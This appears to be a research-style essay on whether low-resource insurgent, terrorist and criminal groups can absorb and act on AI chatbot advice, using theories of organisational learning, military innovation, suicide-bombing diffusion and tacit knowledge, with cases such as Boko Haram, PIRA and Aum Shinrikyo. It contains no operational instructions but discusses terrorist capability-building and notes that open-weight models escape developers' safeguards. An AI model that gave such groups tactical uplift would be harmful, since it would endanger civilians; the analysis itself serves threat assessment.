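# Whether low-resource violent organisations can absorb and act on AI advice

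## What would it take for an armed group to use AI advice?

Insurgents, terrorists and criminals can use the same AI chatbots as everyone else, and some already do. Former members of Boko Haram, the Nigerian jihadist group, told Cambridge University researchers that fighters had asked AI systems for tactical advice, according to Vision of Humanity's *Terror groups are using Frontier AI to improve their tactical planning*. How much a group gains depends partly on the model and partly on the group. Advice has no effect in the field until someone understands it, believes it, gets it to the people who need it and acts on it.

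*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports a trial in which access to a large language model (the kind of AI behind chatbots) raised novices' accuracy on biology questions from about 5 percent to over 17 percent. The novices only had to submit answers. Farmers in Malawi who ask an AI app about their crops must also act on the advice, and even getting it is slow. The Star's *How AI is helping some small-scale farmers weather a changing climate* (2025) describes Patrick Napanja, a support agent who brings a smartphone to farmers who have none. Sometimes they spend most of an hour-long meeting waiting for replies to load. An armed group in a similar place has the same network problems while an army is searching for it.

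### Which organisations, and what they lack

The groups in question are insurgents, who fight a government for power or territory, terrorist groups, drug cartels and street gangs. These categories overlap. *Aptitude for Destruction* (Jackson et al., RAND, 2005) treats terrorism as a tactic, which it defines as premeditated violence, or the threat of it, by which a nonstate group tries to coerce more people than it directly harms, for a political or social end. On that view, "terrorist group" is shorthand for a group that has chosen the tactic. Hizballah, one of the study's cases, moved from mostly terrorist attacks on international targets in Beirut towards guerrilla war against Israeli forces in southern Lebanon. Cartels and gangs mainly want money, but they also have to learn, and researchers had studied drug cartels as learning organisations before the RAND team studied terrorist groups.

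A low-resource violent organisation is a group of any of these kinds with little money, few trained specialists and poor infrastructure compared with a state. A group may have only some of these shortages. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that pursued chemical and biological weapons, spent heavily on its biological programme but still failed because it lacked knowledge. Another group may have money but no member who reads well, or a good phone but nowhere to charge it. Safety from attack is also a resource. The RAND team saw a clear divide in learning ability between groups that had a haven in which to experiment and groups that did not. An outside sponsor can fill several of these gaps at once. When Hizballah's equipment stopped working against Israeli countermeasures, its state sponsors supplied something better, whereas the Provisional IRA (PIRA) in Northern Ireland had to use its own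 members' time to adapt what it had.

### Absorptive capacity

The best-known account of why some organisations can use outside knowledge and others cannot comes from research on business firms. In *Absorptive Capacity*, Cohen and Levinthal (1990) used the term for a firm's ability to recognise the value of new outside information, assimilate it and apply it to commercial ends. *Microfoundations of Internal and External Absorptive Capacity Routines* reports that over 10,000 papers, chapters and books cited the idea in its first twenty years. The concept does not depend on the ends being commercial, so it can be applied to any organisation.

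Cohen and Levinthal's central claim is that this ability depends largely on what the members already know about related matters. They start from the psychology of memory. People store a new fact by linking it to old ones, so a person with nothing to link it to may memorise an instruction and still be unable to use it. Cohen and Levinthal cite an experiment in which students who had already learned the programming language Pascal learned a second language, LISP, much more effectively than students who started with LISP, because the Pascal students already understood what the various programming concepts were for.

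An organisation's capacity to use knowledge depends on how well its members share what they know, as well as on what each of them knows. Firms often rely on a "gatekeeper", someone who follows outside developments and explains them to colleagues. Cohen and Levinthal argue that a good gatekeeper is not enough, because colleagues need some background of their own to understand the explanation. They also describe "lockout", in which a firm that neglects a fast-moving field can no longer recognise what it is missing, so it continues to neglect the field and catching up becomes harder every year.

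Their evidence is indirect, because they had data on research spending in 1,719 business units of American manufacturing firms but no measure of learning itself. They reasoned that if firms do research partly to understand other people's research, firms should spend more where outside knowledge is harder to absorb. As predicted, spending rose more with the importance of basic science, which seldom addresses a firm's own problems, than with the importance of applied science. This supports the theory for companies that can advertise for engineers and send staff on courses. An armed group can do little of either in the open, which probably makes prior knowledge matter more.

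Chatbots can make knowledge easier to absorb. Cohen and Levinthal argue that knowledge is easier to absorb when it is simple, explicit and suited to the user's needs. If absorbing it requires no expertise at all, prior research makes no difference. A chatbot's reply to a specific question is explicit and fits the question, and the user can ask for a simpler version. The theory therefore predicts that weak organisations will get more from easy advice than from hard advice. Money and structure matter too. In Michael Horowitz's adoption-capacity theory, the spread of an innovation depends on how much money and organisational change it requires.

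### How violent groups learn

Jackson and colleagues applied this kind of thinking to violent groups. They studied Aum Shinrikyo, Hizballah, PIRA, the Southeast Asian group Jemaah Islamiyah and the radical environmentalist movement. They read the published record, interviewed officials and academics who knew the groups, and tried out their conclusions on about 25 practitioners and scholars at a workshop. In their account, learning consists of four processes. A group acquires knowledge, from outside or from its own experience, and interprets it by working out what it implies for present and future activities. It then distributes the knowledge to the members who need it, and stores it so that the group still has it after those members die, leave or go to prison.

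The order of these processes can vary, and some can be skipped. PIRA members who used a weapon could judge their own handling of it and improve without telling anyone. When the weapon itself failed, they probably had to tell the group's engineers, because only the engineers could understand the fault. The RAND team also stress that change alone does not prove learning, since a group may change its habits by accident or for an unrelated reason. They count a change as learning only if it is lasting, beneficial and intended by someone in the group.

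The team picked groups with a reputation for innovation, so the book is much more informative about how capable groups learn than about how ordinary ones fail to. It also predates chatbots by many years. But it holds up well as a list of what any group has to do.

### Six steps from question to practice

Together, the two accounts give a sequence of six steps: asking a useful question, getting an answer, judging it, passing it on, acting on it and keeping the lesson. The first two steps are acquisition, the third is interpretation, the fourth is distribution and the sixth is storage. The fifth comes from Cohen and Levinthal, whose definition ends with applying what one has learned.

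A harmless request shows the steps involved. Suppose a group carries its food by motorcycle, and one motorcycle starts when cold but dies after ten minutes. Somebody first has to think of asking the AI for help. Cohen and Levinthal expected organisations with modest absorptive capacity to look for new ideas only after something has gone wrong, as it has here. But "my motorcycle is broken" will produce only a general list of possible faults. A more useful question would include how long the engine runs and whether it starts again once it has cooled. The rider needs some mechanical knowledge to realise that these details matter.

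To get an answer, a group needs a charged phone, a connection and a language the model can handle. Literacy matters less than it did, since the app in Malawi takes spoken questions and photographs and can reply aloud. Models will answer questions about engines but may well refuse questions about weapons, because developers build in safeguards meant to prevent harmful help. Those safeguards are less effective on an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run without the developer's oversight.

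Suppose the AI's reply gives two possible causes that both fit the symptoms, a blocked air vent in the fuel cap or an ignition coil that fails when it gets hot. Someone has to judge which to check first and whether the advice applies to this engine. A mechanic would loosen the cap, which costs nothing, before looking for a new coil. A rider without that background may buy the coil, or may decide the advice is nonsense and ignore it. Jackson and colleagues add that interpreting advice takes time and an open mind as well as knowledge, and a group on the run is short of time.

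In an armed group, the person who asks an AI how to repair a motorcycle is often not the mechanic who does the work. The advice then risks transmission loss, which is when part of a message goes missing or changes as it passes between levels of an organisation. Devex's *The AI apps helping the world's low-income farmers work smarter* describes a case where relaying advice worked. Christina Matsenga, a Malawian farmer without a smartphone, had a goat that had stopped eating. An agent photographed the goat, sent the pictures to a chatbot and read its advice aloud to her in Chichewa, the local language. That advice passed through only one person, who spoke to her face to face. With two more people in between, "check the cap, then the coil" may reach a mechanic as "change the coil". Mechanics who ask the AI themselves avoid this loss.

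If the coil really is at fault, somebody has to find one that fits and then remove the old one, which takes two kinds of knowledge. Explicit knowledge is what one person can write down and a stranger can follow, such as the order in which to remove the parts. Tacit knowledge is know-how that people gain by doing, or by working beside someone skilled, and find hard to put into words. For example, a mechanic can feel through the spanner that a rusted bolt is about to snap. The RAND team argue that few activities need only one kind, and they cite Aum, which gathered a wide range of scientific literature for its biological programme but did not seek out people with the practical skill.

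The group also has to retain what it learns. If the rider who fixed the motorcycle leaves, the others may not remember to check the cap when the next engine dies after ten minutes. Knowledge held only in members' memories is easily lost, and older groups tend to put what they know into manuals, routines and specialised units. A chatbot changes this step more than the others because a group that forgets the answer can ask again, but asking again cannot restore hands-on knowledge such as the feel of a bolt.

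If each of the six steps had an independent 80 percent chance of success, only about a quarter of requests would get through all of them (0.8⁶ ≈ 0.26). The 80 percent figure is invented, and real steps are not independent, since a group without a mechanic will be worse at asking the question, judging the answer and making the repair. A group can also try again, and with ten independent attempts at the same odds, the chance of at least one success is about 95 percent. The consequences of a failed attempt therefore matter a great deal. A botched engine repair wastes an afternoon, but early in PIRA's campaign its own bombs killed more of its members than the British Army did.

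### Uplift and the three outcomes

AI researchers use "uplift" to mean how much more a person or group can do with an AI model than without it, but the definition varies. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) contrasts a RAND paper, which used the term for any improvement in human performance from access to AI, with the UK AI Safety Institute, which applied it to harmful tasks that bad actors might carry out. OpenAI rarely used the term, and when it did, it meant the difference between one model version and another.

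*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) proposes to measure uplift as a ratio, U = HAI/H, where HAI is how well people perform with AI and H is how well they perform alone. A value of 1 means no gain. The ratio makes different tasks comparable, but it can make a small gain look large when people start from a low base. The biology novices who went from about 5 to 17 percent have a ratio of roughly 3.4, yet they still got more than four in five questions wrong. If people could not do the task at all without AI, H is zero and the ratio is undefined.

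Uplift figures feed into threat models, which set out who might cause harm, with what means and by what steps. In many threat models about AI, the user is a competent individual with some technical training who puts an AI model's output into practice alone. This person has nobody to pass the advice on to and little need to store the lesson for others, so only four of the six steps apply. An organisation has more people and usually more money, but it has to complete all six.

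Reports of armed groups and AI often confuse three outcomes that need different evidence. The first is using AI. The group with the dead motorcycle has used it as soon as somebody types the question, and a chat log or a credible witness can establish that. The second is benefiting from AI, which here means getting the motorcycle back on the road sooner or more cheaply than by searching the web or paying a village mechanic. Showing this requires a comparison, and a member's belief that the advice helped is weak evidence. The third is doing something otherwise impossible, which here would mean a repair that no manual, hired mechanic or patient trial and error could have achieved. This is the case in which H is zero, and it is the hardest to prove because a researcher has to rule out every other route. The claims about Boko Haram do not go this far. HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using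 Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks* reports that some former members were open to mass-casualty weapons, but that the group's use of AI so far remains conventional.

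## Why do some armed groups adopt new methods and others not?

According to adoption-capacity theory, the spread of a new method depends on how much money and organisational change it requires. The political scientist Michael Horowitz set out the theory in *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010). The book is mainly about navies and nuclear weapons, but it also tests the theory on the spread of suicide bombing among armed groups.

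### Money and organisational change

The theory is about changes in how an armed force fights. New equipment usually plays a part, but owning it is not enough. The British navy invented the aircraft carrier in 1918, but because it was the best in the world at fighting with battleships, it wanted the carrier's planes to spot targets for them. The American and Japanese navies instead used the carrier as a mobile airfield, which transformed naval war, as Horowitz (2018) recounts in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*.

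Financial intensity is the amount of money and other resources that an organisation must mobilise to adopt an innovation. It depends mostly on the price of each unit of hardware, and it is lower when the technology also has civilian uses. Organisational capital, which every innovation also requires, is an organisation's capacity to change, as shown in its doctrine, education and training. According to the *Book Review* in the Yale Review of International Studies, an innovation's financial and organisational requirements determine how fast it spreads and how likely anyone is to attempt it. Whether an attempt succeeds depends on whether the organisation has the money and organisational capital that the innovation requires.

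Prices are fairly easy to find, but organisational capital is hard to measure, so Horowitz uses three indicators. The first is critical task focus, or how narrowly an organisation defines its job. His example of a bad focus is the US Army in Vietnam, which treated overwhelming firepower almost as a goal in itself and was slow to learn counterinsurgency. The second is how much an organisation spends on experiments. The third is organisational age, which for a national military means the years since a change of regime or a major lost war. Older organisations tend to have more layers of people who can block a change, and more members whose rank depends on the old way of doing things. Horowitz estimates how much organisational capital an innovation requires by looking at the first organisation that mastered it.

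| Money needed | Organisational change needed | Horowitz's example | Expected spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | Aircraft carriers | Very slow, with a long lead for the first to succeed |
| High | Low | Nuclear weapons | Slow, and mostly among rich states |
| Low | High | Suicide bombing | Money stops nobody, but rigid organisations lag |
| Low | Low | None | Fast and wide, with a short lead for the first |

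Horowitz's remaining case, the battleship fleets of around 1900, is in the middle on both counts. None of his cases is low on both, where chatbots seem to belong, so his book does not test the theory's prediction for that row.

The Yale Review of International Studies also objects that Horowitz never properly defines organisational capital. Without a clear definition, an organisation's success can be taken as proof that it had the capacity to succeed, which is circular. Horowitz tries to avoid this by measuring capacity as it stood before the innovation appeared. The review adds that an old organisation may have survived because it adapts well, in which case age would suggest more capacity to adopt, rather than less. It also objects that the theory covers the ability to adopt but largely leaves out the wish to. This objection matters most for the test on armed groups.

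### The test on suicide bombing

In a suicide attack, the attacker's death is a necessary part of the act. In FPRI's *The History and Future of Suicide Terrorism* (2008), Horowitz treats the tactic as a military innovation that takes little money but is hard for an organisation to adopt. An attack costs about $150, but the group has to recruit and train differently, replace the people it loses, and persuade its members to accept a practice that guarantees some of them will die.

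Horowitz's *Nonstate Actors and the Diffusion of Innovations* (2010) started with a database of 823 terrorist groups active between 1968 and 2006. He kept the 233 that had carried out more than one attack and killed at least one person, because many of the others may have existed only in name. Of these, 41 had used suicide attacks. He had little evidence on most groups' experiments or task focus, so he used age as a proxy for organisational capital. He calculated age by subtracting a group's founding year from 2006, which makes PIRA 37 and the Palestinian group Hamas 18.

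He then used logistic regression, which estimates how each factor changes the odds of a yes-or-no outcome. With age as the only factor, the coefficient is −0.066 per year, so each extra year lowers the odds of adoption by about 6%, and the odds halve in a little over ten years. After he added the groups' motivations, regions and links to al-Qaeda, the coefficient was −0.048, which means the odds halve in about fourteen years.

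Almost all of this effect came from religiously motivated groups. For those aged five years or under, the estimated probability of adoption was 50 to 60 percent, falling to 27 percent at fifteen years and 15 percent at twenty-two. For other groups it was about 8 percent at most, and the decline with age was not statistically significant. Horowitz suggests that religious networks gave young groups access to teachers. His data cannot show whether this holds for religious groups in general, since 69 of the 75 in the data were Islamic and none of the other six adopted the tactic.

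A strong link to al-Qaeda multiplied a group's odds of adoption by about 6.5 (e^1.874), with the other factors held constant. Horowitz distinguishes direct diffusion, in which one group trains or advises another, from indirect diffusion, in which a group copies what it has seen or read about. Nearly every adopter had a direct or indirect link to an earlier adopter. Most of these links led back to Hizballah in the 1980s and to al-Qaeda later. Horowitz accepts that groups may look for a teacher only after deciding to adopt, but replies that they would not need one if the method were easy to copy.

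Horowitz's main example is al-Qaeda. By the mid-1990s it had money, weapons and committed members, but it had mostly financed and trained others, so it had no settled way of attacking. Osama bin Laden sent senior members to learn from Hizballah, despite the deep theological differences between his Sunni movement and the Shia group. Al-Qaeda used what they learned in the 1998 bombings of two American embassies in East Africa. Horowitz, who takes the story from the 9/11 Commission's report, concludes that al-Qaeda needed tacit knowledge. But he also writes that the visitors took careful notes, and FPRI says they returned with what were effectively blueprints. Part of what they gained was therefore explicit knowledge that they could not get elsewhere.

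PIRA, by contrast, never adopted suicide attacks, although it was very good at improving the methods it already used. It started in 1969, wrote complicated training manuals and organised itself into brigades and battalions like a regular army. One of its tests of a good operation was the safety of its volunteers, as it called its members. Horowitz argues that a group with this rule could hardly adopt a tactic that required volunteers to die. He gives a similar but less detailed explanation for ETA, the Basque separatist group, pointing to its age and bureaucracy.

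Fatah, the largest faction of the Palestine Liberation Organization, adopted suicide bombing in the uprising that began in 2000, years after Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad. Its members had won their standing through hijackings, kidnappings and remote attacks. In Horowitz's account, they had reason to resist a method that made their expertise less valuable, and many people in the group could reject it.

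### A dispute over what the numbers mean

Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli reanalysed the case in *The spread of military innovations* (2014) and concluded that it does not support the theory. Their reply to Horowitz's defence, *Authors' Response to Michael C. Horowitz* (2015), restates the argument and quotes him at length.

Their most damaging criticism is that Horowitz's age variable measures how long ago a group started rather than how long it existed. Suppose one group formed in 1983, another in 2005, and each lasted a single year. Neither had time to grow a bureaucracy, yet Horowitz's formula gives them ages of 23 and 1. This matters because 18 of the 41 adopters started after the attacks of 11 September 2001, when suicide bombing was already famous, and some of them may have formed intending to use it. The supposed effect of youth could therefore be an effect of the period.

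Gilli and Gilli also argue that size is a better measure of rigidity than age, because the business research that Horowitz draws on is largely about big firms. Horowitz had suggested in a footnote that larger groups might be less likely to adopt, but he lacked the data to check. Gilli and Gilli sorted the groups into four size classes, from under a hundred members to over ten thousand. In some of their models size had no effect, and in others larger groups were more likely to adopt, the opposite of what they took the theory to predict.

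Gilli and Gilli's remaining criticism is that Horowitz assumed every terrorist group has an interest in a tactic that works, because every group is fighting for survival. Under that assumption, the 192 groups that never used suicide attacks must have been unable to, but many may not have wanted to. Gilli and Gilli therefore added a measure of motive, the number of armoured vehicles per hundred soldiers in the army that each group faced. Horowitz's key variable then lost statistical significance in seven of nine models.

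The same measure supports Gilli and Gilli's rival explanation, that groups turn to suicide attacks when a strong enemy makes ordinary attacks ineffective. Groups that faced more heavily mechanised armies were more likely to adopt suicide attacks, even after allowing for national wealth and type of government. To rule out that armies had bought vehicles in response to suicide attacks, Gilli and Gilli repeated the analysis with figures from 1981, before the first such campaign. They also found that about 77 percent of suicide attacks were on security or political targets, which are usually guarded.

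In January 2015 Horowitz replied, according to Gilli and Gilli, that his theory's core prediction compares groups that started before 1981, when suicide terrorism was new, with those that started later. He offered new tests that left out groups which had disappeared before 1987. He said that group size was irrelevant to his theory and that the four size classes were too coarse. He also objected that most suicide attacks are on fixed sites such as police stations, so the number of armoured vehicles is a poor guide to how well an army protects its targets. The vehicle data stop in 2001, before the decade with the most prominent attacks. Gilli and Gilli responded that a before-and-after comparison cannot distinguish a flexible organisation from one that formed when there were already many examples to copy. They left out later vehicle data because several countries raised military spending in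 response to suicide terrorism.

A cultural explanation competes with both. In *Cultural Resonance and the Diffusion of Suicide Bombings*, Braun and Genkin (2014) argue that suicide bombing spreads more easily in collectivist societies, where people put the group's interests ahead of their own, because attackers are easier to recruit and the public is less likely to turn against self-sacrifice. They support this with case studies, surveys and experiments, and they find a strong correlation between collectivism and adoption. Their main test is an event history analysis, which models when something happens as well as whether it does, so it suits a question about timing better than ages counted back from 2006.

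### What survives

The age result cannot support the theory because, as Gilli and Gilli argue, the measure does not separate a group's age from its period, and Horowitz's new tests do not fix this. The result loses significance in most of Gilli and Gilli's models, but that shows only that the data cannot isolate an effect of rigidity. They do not deny that organisation matters for military innovation in general, and their work on drone warfare found that organisational difficulties slow its spread.

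The rival explanations also have gaps. Hamas, Islamic Jihad and Fatah all came from the same society and fought the same army, so neither culture nor Israel's armoured vehicles can easily explain why Fatah adopted the tactic so much later. Rigidity can explain the delay, but Fatah also spent much of the 1990s negotiating with Israel, which is a simpler reason for holding back. But a group's age only increases, so it cannot explain why Hizballah took up the tactic and later dropped it. FPRI reports that Hizballah's leaders stopped because the attacks no longer brought the same success, which is a better explanation.

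The finding about links is stronger, and a separate study partly confirms it. *Twenty-first Century Diffusion Patterns* (Knoll, 2016) traced suicide bombing from 1981 to 2000 and found that it passed between groups with a shared social network in 11 of 12 instances. The study also traced seven types of improvised bomb during the Iraq War of 2003 to 2011, when groups had the internet. The simpler types spread between groups with no social connection, but the more complex ones still spread only within networks. With so few cases this is suggestive at best, but it fits the idea that published information is less able to replace a teacher when a method is hard than when it is simple.

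None of the critics disputes the broader claim that some methods require more of an organisation than others. But no one has shown that a single number, such as a group's age, can predict which groups will meet those requirements.

### What the theory predicts for chatbots

Chatbots seem exceptionally easy to adopt. Many are free, they run on an ordinary phone, and people can start using them without asking a commander. In *AI and the Diffusion of Global Power*, Horowitz classes AI as a general-purpose technology, like the steam engine, and expects such technologies to spread quickly because so much of the research is commercial. Audrey Kurth Cronin, a scholar of terrorism, reaches a similar expectation from a different theory. According to Clara Broekaert and Colin Clarke's summary, she holds that violent extremists typically adopt technologies that are cheap and easy to get. If these accounts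 are right, most armed groups, old and young, should already be using chatbots, and the first adopters should have gained only a brief advantage.

Horowitz writes in his 2018 article that AI is not itself a military innovation, and that his theory needs adapting before anyone applies it to AI. AI is closer to electricity, which mattered because of what people connected to it, so the demands on an organisation depend on how it uses AI. *AI and the Diffusion of Global Power* gives the example of an air force, which would be disrupted far more by replacing a few expensive piloted jets with swarms of cheap drones than by adopting software that helps analysts detect missile launches. Horowitz was writing about states and AI systems built for single tasks, but the same distinction applies to an armed group with a chatbot.

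Suppose a group's storekeeper has ordered food from memory for twenty years, and a new recruit asks a chatbot for a better schedule. Asking takes two minutes, but using the schedule requires the group to change its routine. Somebody has to take on the job of counting the sacks every week, and the drivers have to come on different days. If the schedule is wrong, somebody has to notice before the food runs out. The group also needs some trust in an outside source, and the storekeeper has to accept correction from a beginner. The storekeeper has the same reason to resist as Fatah's hijackers had.

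Some advice requires much less. If the storekeeper asks how to keep rice dry, the answer improves a job he already does, and nobody loses standing. The theory draws on research on firms, which found that established organisations do well with such improvements and badly with changes that make their skills obsolete. It therefore predicts that chatbot advice that improves existing work would help experienced groups most, because they have more work to improve and more people who can judge the advice. Flexible groups would benefit most from advice that replaces existing work, which many older groups would try and then give up.

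*Virtual Plotters. Drones. Weaponized AI?* describes a similar delay between trying a technology and succeeding with it. The report divides how violent groups adopt a technology into stages, and a group's success rate improves significantly only at the third, called breakthrough. Before that, the group learns through repeated use, and it also benefits when the company behind the product improves it for ordinary customers.

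The public record up to 2025 suggests that many groups tried generative AI but fewer benefited from it. In *Mapping Terrorist AI Use*, Wells (2025) found that terrorists' adoption of generative AI had been slow, ad hoc and experimental. The Afghan-based branch of the jihadist organisation Islamic State (ISIS) released news bulletins with AI-generated presenters in the spring of 2024, but this did not become an established practice. Wells compares the pattern with an MIT study's finding that 95 percent of generative AI pilot programmes had failed. Models have improved a great deal since then, so the failure rate may be out of date.

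Armed groups may be slow to adopt new methods for reasons other than organisational rigidity. Wells doubts that rigidity explains why terrorists have taken up AI more slowly than criminal organisations, because many of those criminal organisations are themselves long-established and hierarchical. He suggests that many terrorist groups may see little need to change because their present methods work well enough where they operate. Gilli and Gilli similarly argue that groups adopt a method when they have a reason to, whatever their capacity.

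The public record also misses a lot, because outsiders can see propaganda but not the questions a commander types into a phone. While outside observers were describing experiments, both factions of Boko Haram were setting up dedicated AI units. The researcher Antonia Juelich learned this from 27 former members, who also said that ISIS had trained some of the group's commanders, according to The Decoder's *Terrorist groups are using every major AI chatbot for attack planning*. Small Wars Journal's *Is AI Moving From Propaganda to Operations in Terrorist Organizations?* (2026) reports Juelich's argument that AI is becoming an organisational capability for terrorists as well as a propaganda tool.

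Boko Haram fits some parts of the theory better than others. It dates from the early 2000s, so it is an exception to any simple rule that old groups do not change. The age of the members may matter more than the age of the organisation. CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* notes that younger members who knew modern communications technology drove many of Islamic State's efforts. The training fits the finding about links between groups, since people passed knowledge from one group to another even though the tool was designed for beginners. The existence of AI units suggests that the leaders thought it was not enough for individual fighters to ask occasional questions. None of this shows that the units were useful, since a group can create a unit for a fashionable technology and, like many companies, get little from it.

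A proper test would compare groups that had the same chatbots but differed in their roles, routines and outside contacts, and would measure both how much each group used the chatbots and how much it gained. If benefiting from chatbots requires little of an organisation, the groups that use them most should gain the most, whatever their structure. If it requires reorganisation, use should be widespread but gains concentrated in a few groups.

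## How much violent skill can be learned from instructions?

Nearly every group that adopted suicide bombing had a link to an earlier adopter, which suggests that instructions alone are often not enough. The best explanation comes from research on scientists, who have trouble repeating one another's results even though they publish detailed accounts of their work.

### Why some know-how resists writing

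The idea of tacit knowledge comes from Michael Polanyi, a physical chemist who turned to philosophy. In *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) he started from the fact that "we can know more than we can tell". Most people can pick out a friend's face among thousands but cannot explain how. His other well-known example is riding a bicycle. A cyclist who starts to fall to one side stays upright by steering towards that side, and for a given angle of lean, the sharpness of the curve is inversely proportional to the square of the speed. Cyclists follow this rule without having heard of it, and memorising it does not keep a beginner from falling.

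The two examples involve different obstacles. People struggle to describe a face in words, whereas the rule for riding a bicycle has already been written down but is no use without practice. Polanyi saw that the difficulty with faces could be reduced. Police had begun to give witnesses pictures of noses, mouths and other features, from which they could assemble a face they could not describe.

In *The TEA Set* (1974), the sociologist Harry Collins looked for tacit knowledge in a setting where success was easy to check. He followed seven British laboratories building a new kind of gas laser, which a Canadian defence laboratory had announced in 1970. The laser was small and cost between £500 and £2,000, and someone who had already built the simpler version could make another in a few days. The Canadians published papers about it and received visitors from all over the world. But nobody Collins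 spoke to had built one from written sources alone, although several had tried. The laboratories that succeeded had visited or telephoned one with a working laser, or had taken on someone who had worked there.

Part of the trouble was that scientists withheld information. A member of the Canadian laboratory told Collins that an article always contains enough to show that you have done the work, but never enough to let anyone else do it. Rival laboratories answered visitors' questions truthfully but volunteered nothing, so a visitor who did not know that a detail mattered would not know to ask about it. Often the hosts did not know which details mattered either. One laboratory gave others the impression that certain metal parts had to be machined very precisely, which one of those laboratories found impossible. But a British laboratory had built a working laser with parts filed roughly to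 shape, and an American one had done so with lengths of aluminium banister rail.

Collins described another missing detail in a *Physics Today* Q&A (2021). A circuit diagram shows which components connect but not how far apart they should be. Builders who had only the diagram put one heavy component on the bench, where it seemed to belong, which made the wire from it too long for the laser to work. Anyone who had visited a working laser had seen that component held up close to where the wire ended.

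These were trained physicists in equipped laboratories, so a group without specialists would probably do worse. But the laser was new and few people had written about it, whereas most of what armed groups do is old, and many people have had time to record the details that beginners miss.

Skill held by people can disappear with them. MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) argued in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* that if all design work stopped and the last designers had no successors to teach, nuclear weapons would in a qualified sense have been "uninvented". The documents would survive, but a state that wanted the weapons again would have to rediscover part of what the designers had known.

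MacKenzie and Spinardi drew on designers' recollections and the history of how nuclear weapons spread. The physicists who began the American project thought that the hard part would be producing the nuclear material. As MacKenzie and Spinardi recount in The Independent, Eugene Wigner advised fellow physicist Edward Teller not to join the new laboratory at Los Alamos because designing the bomb would be too easy. Los Alamos ended up with several thousand staff, many of them working on engineering problems that the physicists had underestimated.

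For an armed group, such a loss matters most when only one or two people had mastered a complicated method. New members can learn simple methods by trial and error.

### Manuals, forums and failed plots

Kenney (2010), in *Beyond the Internet*, applied a similar distinction to Islamist terrorists. He used two ancient Greek words: techne, the abstract technical knowledge found in manuals, and metis, the practical knowledge that comes from experience and fits a particular situation. He concluded that militants could share a great deal of techne online, along with religious and political material, but that the internet was a poor way to pass on metis. He thought this was one likely reason al-Qaeda had not made more use of the internet for training. Many people at the time believed instead that the internet allowed terrorists to prepare for attacks without going to a training camp.

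Failed plots show how much metis covers. Najibullah Zazi, who planned to attack the New York subway in 2009, drew attention by driving across the country at more than 90 miles an hour with bomb materials in his car. A manual could have told him not to speed, but its author probably wouldn't have thought to include that. The man who left a car bomb in Times Square in 2010 had trained for weeks in Pakistan, yet the bomb failed and early reports called it amateurish. His case supports Kenney's view that experience is necessary, and counts against the idea that brief training with a teacher is enough.

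The political scientist John Mueller discusses both men in an assessment of the Islamist plots against the United States that had come to light since September 2001. He found that the internet made some things easier for the plotters but was rarely necessary. It sometimes helped the police more than the plotters, mainly because so many of the plotters were incompetent. Even if the internet was rarely necessary, it may have saved months for a plotter who could otherwise have learned from a book or a teacher.

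In *The Internet* (2008), Anne Stenersen of the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment asked whether al-Qaeda was running a "virtual training camp". She found something closer to a library, which sympathisers stocked and used largely on their own. In late 2004, the biggest collection held around 300 Arabic documents totalling some 10,000 pages. Some came from veterans of the Afghan war and others from enthusiasts with little or no experience of fighting. The enthusiasts often could not tell whether what they copied was correct, and other forum members knew too little to point out the mistakes, so beginners had trouble picking out the good material.

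Even good material assumed prior knowledge. Hizballah's training videos were far better made than most, but one forum member complained that one of them explained nothing and was only for people who already had advanced skills. Cohen and Levinthal's work on absorptive capacity would predict this.

Forum members could also ask questions. In al-Firdaws, one of the largest forums, about 4 percent of the discussions were in the section on equipment and preparation, compared with 24 percent in the section for communiqués and reports. The people who answered questions as "experts" seldom seemed to have practical experience. Stenersen suggests members of real cells stayed away because they knew intelligence services were watching, and because they still thought it best to train in person.

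Kenney's inference from al-Qaeda's behaviour is weaker if surveillance kept experienced people off the forums, because the low use of online training is then weaker evidence about whether practical skill can be taught online. *The Internet* gives only one example of an al-Qaeda affiliate that seriously tried online training, the branch in Saudi Arabia. It launched a training magazine in 2004, after the security situation there had made ordinary training difficult, and invited readers to email questions. The magazine ran to 22 issues, but no other influential group copied the idea.

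Two further pieces of evidence support Kenney's view. The jihadist strategist Abu Musab al-Suri wanted to use the internet to help bring training into every Muslim home, but he insisted that the most dangerous practical work be done only under an experienced specialist. Petter Nesser, a colleague of Stenersen's, studied how jihadist cells in Europe had trained since the late 1990s and found only one possible case of a cell that had developed its abilities entirely online. The others preferred to train in person even when it was riskier.

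Stenersen later saw more potential in online teaching. In *'Bomb-making for Beginners'* she reported that jihadist online courses attracted a lot of interest but had few active participants. Her *Improved terrorist practical learning potentials from internet-based platforms* describes how training material became better at teaching over ten years, which made it easier to learn alone. She still thought jihadists had not fully exploited live interaction with a teacher. Such interaction had become less common on open platforms, and nobody knew how much had moved to encrypted apps.

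### Aum Shinrikyo had scientists but little practice

Aum Shinrikyo had far more resources than a reader of online manuals. According to Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*, the cult had about 10,000 members in Japan by 1995 and was willing to spend millions of dollars on its chemical and biological programmes. It worked on them, with interruptions, for about five years. Its nerve agent killed 13 people on the Tokyo subway in March 1995, after an earlier attack in Matsumoto, but its biological programme does not seem to have harmed anyone.

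The fullest account of what went wrong is *Aum Shinrikyo*, a study by Danzig, Sageman and colleagues (2012) for the Center for a New American Security. They interviewed former leaders of the cult, several of whom had been sentenced to death. The prison limited each interview to an hour and banned recordings. The head of the biological programme did not speak to them, so their account of that programme relies heavily on his colleagues' memories.

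Secrecy badly damaged Aum's programme. Senior members did most of the important work themselves, including driving the trucks. Danzig and colleagues found that this protected the secret but cut the programme off from people who had the skills it lacked, and they expect other groups to face the same dilemma. The cult also liked to make things it could have obtained outside. The British physicists had got their lasers to work by visiting and telephoning people who had already succeeded, which Aum could hardly do. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley (2012), in *Barriers to bioweapons*, regards secrecy as a general problem for covert programmes because it restricts the spread of knowledge inside them as well as from outside.

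Fear of the police also disrupted Aum's weapons work. Danzig and colleagues describe the police as remarkably lax, but Aum's leaders reacted to what they imagined the police would do. In the autumn of 1990, police arrested three of the leaders over a fraudulent land purchase, without knowing about the weapons. Bleek recounts that the cult thought a raid was imminent and dismantled its facilities. People who learn by trial and error need to keep working on the same problem, but Aum repeatedly had to stop and start again.

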